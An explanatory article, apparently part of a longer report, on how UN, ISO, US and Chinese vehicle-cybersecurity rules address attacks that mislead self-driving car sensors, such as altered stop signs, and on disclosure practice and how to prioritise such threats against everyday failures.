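Remote control gives attackers another way to interfere with self-driving cars. The new UN rules allow the companies that operate automated vehicles to switch off the driving system remotely, so someone who broke into an operator's computers might be able to send that command. Britain proposed in April 2026 that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators what security they need, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

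### What manufacturers must do

The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which the EU applies to new cars. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle, an approval authority must check that the manufacturer has assessed the risks, protected the vehicle against them and tested the protection, and must refuse approval if it has not. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring vehicles already on the road for attacks.

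It is unclear how far this covers a sticker on a stop sign. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and the sticker touches no part of the car. Most of the threats in its annex involve servers, networks, software updates or access to the vehicle's computers. Three entries come closer:

- false messages, including satellite navigation messages;
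- interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors;
- manipulation of the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet near a gearbox sensor.

None of the threat descriptions mentions cameras, lidar or altered signs, and the remedies don't fit such attacks. To counter false messages, the vehicle must verify that each message it receives is authentic, but a stop sign has no digital signature to verify. The remedy for manipulated sensors is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but an attacker can put a misleading poster beside the road without accessing the vehicle's systems.

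Manufacturers must also consider "other relevant threats", and after years of published attacks, it would be hard to argue that altered signs are irrelevant. But much depends on the manufacturer's own assessment. Authorities test a sample of the protections and concentrate on the risks that the manufacturer rated high, so one that rates altered signs as a low risk may never have to demonstrate a defence against them.

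The international standard ISO/SAE 21434 has a similar gap. The requirements of Regulation No. 155 correspond closely to those of the standard, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The standard covers how a company organises its security work, from design to the years after production, and includes a method for analysing threats. Whether the company defends against misleading patterns depends on what that analysis finds.

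The clearest statement of what manufacturers should defend against is in *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), from NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency. The guidance is voluntary. It advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, blinded cameras, and inputs that cause false detections by machine-learning systems. It cites McAfee's tape attack and Tencent's sticker attack as examples.

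| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover misleading a sensor from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Binding in the EU and other places that apply it | Only in general terms; most listed threats involve intrusion |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary standard | Depends on the company's own analysis |
| NHTSA guidance | Voluntary | Yes, by name |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | Possibly, through general safety duties; cybersecurity follows Regulation No. 155 |
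| Chinese standards for Level 3 and Level 4 | In preparation in June 2026 | Not yet settled |

The UN rules on automated driving set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). AUTOCRYPT says that an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and must prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable harm. A regulator could argue that a defaced stop sign is foreseeable, especially since NHTSA named the threat in 2022. China helped write the rules and is preparing more detailed mandatory standards based on them, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

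Car security specialists say that the existing rules are too vague. Jing (2025) interviewed 15 of them in 2022 and 2023 for a doctoral thesis, *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles*. They rated the threat list in Regulation No. 155 at an average of 2.77 out of 5, and a Chinese list at 2.72. Those who worked for carmakers said that their companies cared most about passing the test and didn't know how much protection was enough. The sample is small, but the complaint fits the text of the regulation, which sets no success rate that a defence must achieve.

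### Reporting a fault

Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. This works well when the fault is an ordinary bug. Jing reported 14 bugs in the part of Apollo that turns planned paths into steering and speed, and the developers acknowledged and addressed them.

Companies have been less receptive to reports of misleading patterns. Tesla and Mobileye mostly responded to demonstrations on their products by pointing to the driver's responsibility or to newer cameras, though one carmaker investigated the roadside laser attack.

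Part of the reason is technical. Developers can correct an ordinary bug in a few lines of code, but fixing a weakness in a learned model may require retraining, with side effects like the 43-metre error. A maker's reply can also have legal consequences. UNECE requires manufacturers to address vulnerabilities that need a response within a reasonable time, so a company that treats stickers as the driver's problem may conclude that it has nothing to fix. That reasoning doesn't work for a robotaxi, because it has no driver.

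Confidentiality has drawbacks too. The team that tested four production cars on a rooftop agreed not to say which one had failed. This denied attackers a target, but it also means owners of that model can't know their car is affected.

### Which danger should come first?

Many engineers would rather work on ordinary failures than on attacks. Road crashes kill more than 1.2 million people a year, which Sahu and colleagues cite as a reason to develop automated driving. None of the published attacks on perception is known to have killed anyone in traffic, while glare, fog, roadworks and power cuts affect cars every day. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has easier methods, such as removing a stop sign, which would endanger human drivers as well.

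The counterargument is that a deliberate attack can be repeated. Suppose a car accidentally misses a particular stop sign once in a million passes, and a patch makes it miss the sign half the time. If 1,000 cars running the same software each pass the sign once, the expected number of misses rises from 0.001 to 500, at a place and time the attacker chooses. The company could not foresee this from its safety record, because its cars can drive millions of miles before anyone puts up such a patch. The potential harm will also grow as fleets do. The International Energy Agency forecasts up to three million robotaxis by 2035, according to The Straits Times.

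The example probably overstates the threat, because the company would not let 500 cars run the sign. After the first crash or two, it could remove the patch, keep its cars away from the junction or send a software update to the whole fleet. Attacks on the road also spread more slowly than computer viruses, since someone has to put up each patch or aim each laser. The repetition argument is strongest for attacks that are easy to copy and hard to notice, and for attacks that only stop cars, because the company may take longer to realise that someone is causing the stops.

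Much of the work of defending against attacks also makes ordinary driving safer. A camera check that catches deliberate blur may also catch a dirty lens, and a map that records stop signs helps whether an attacker or an overgrown branch has hidden one. But some defences make ordinary driving worse. Adversarial training, for example, worsened perception of distant vehicles in noisy images. Before adopting such a defence, a manufacturer should have evidence that the attack works on its own cars at normal speeds.
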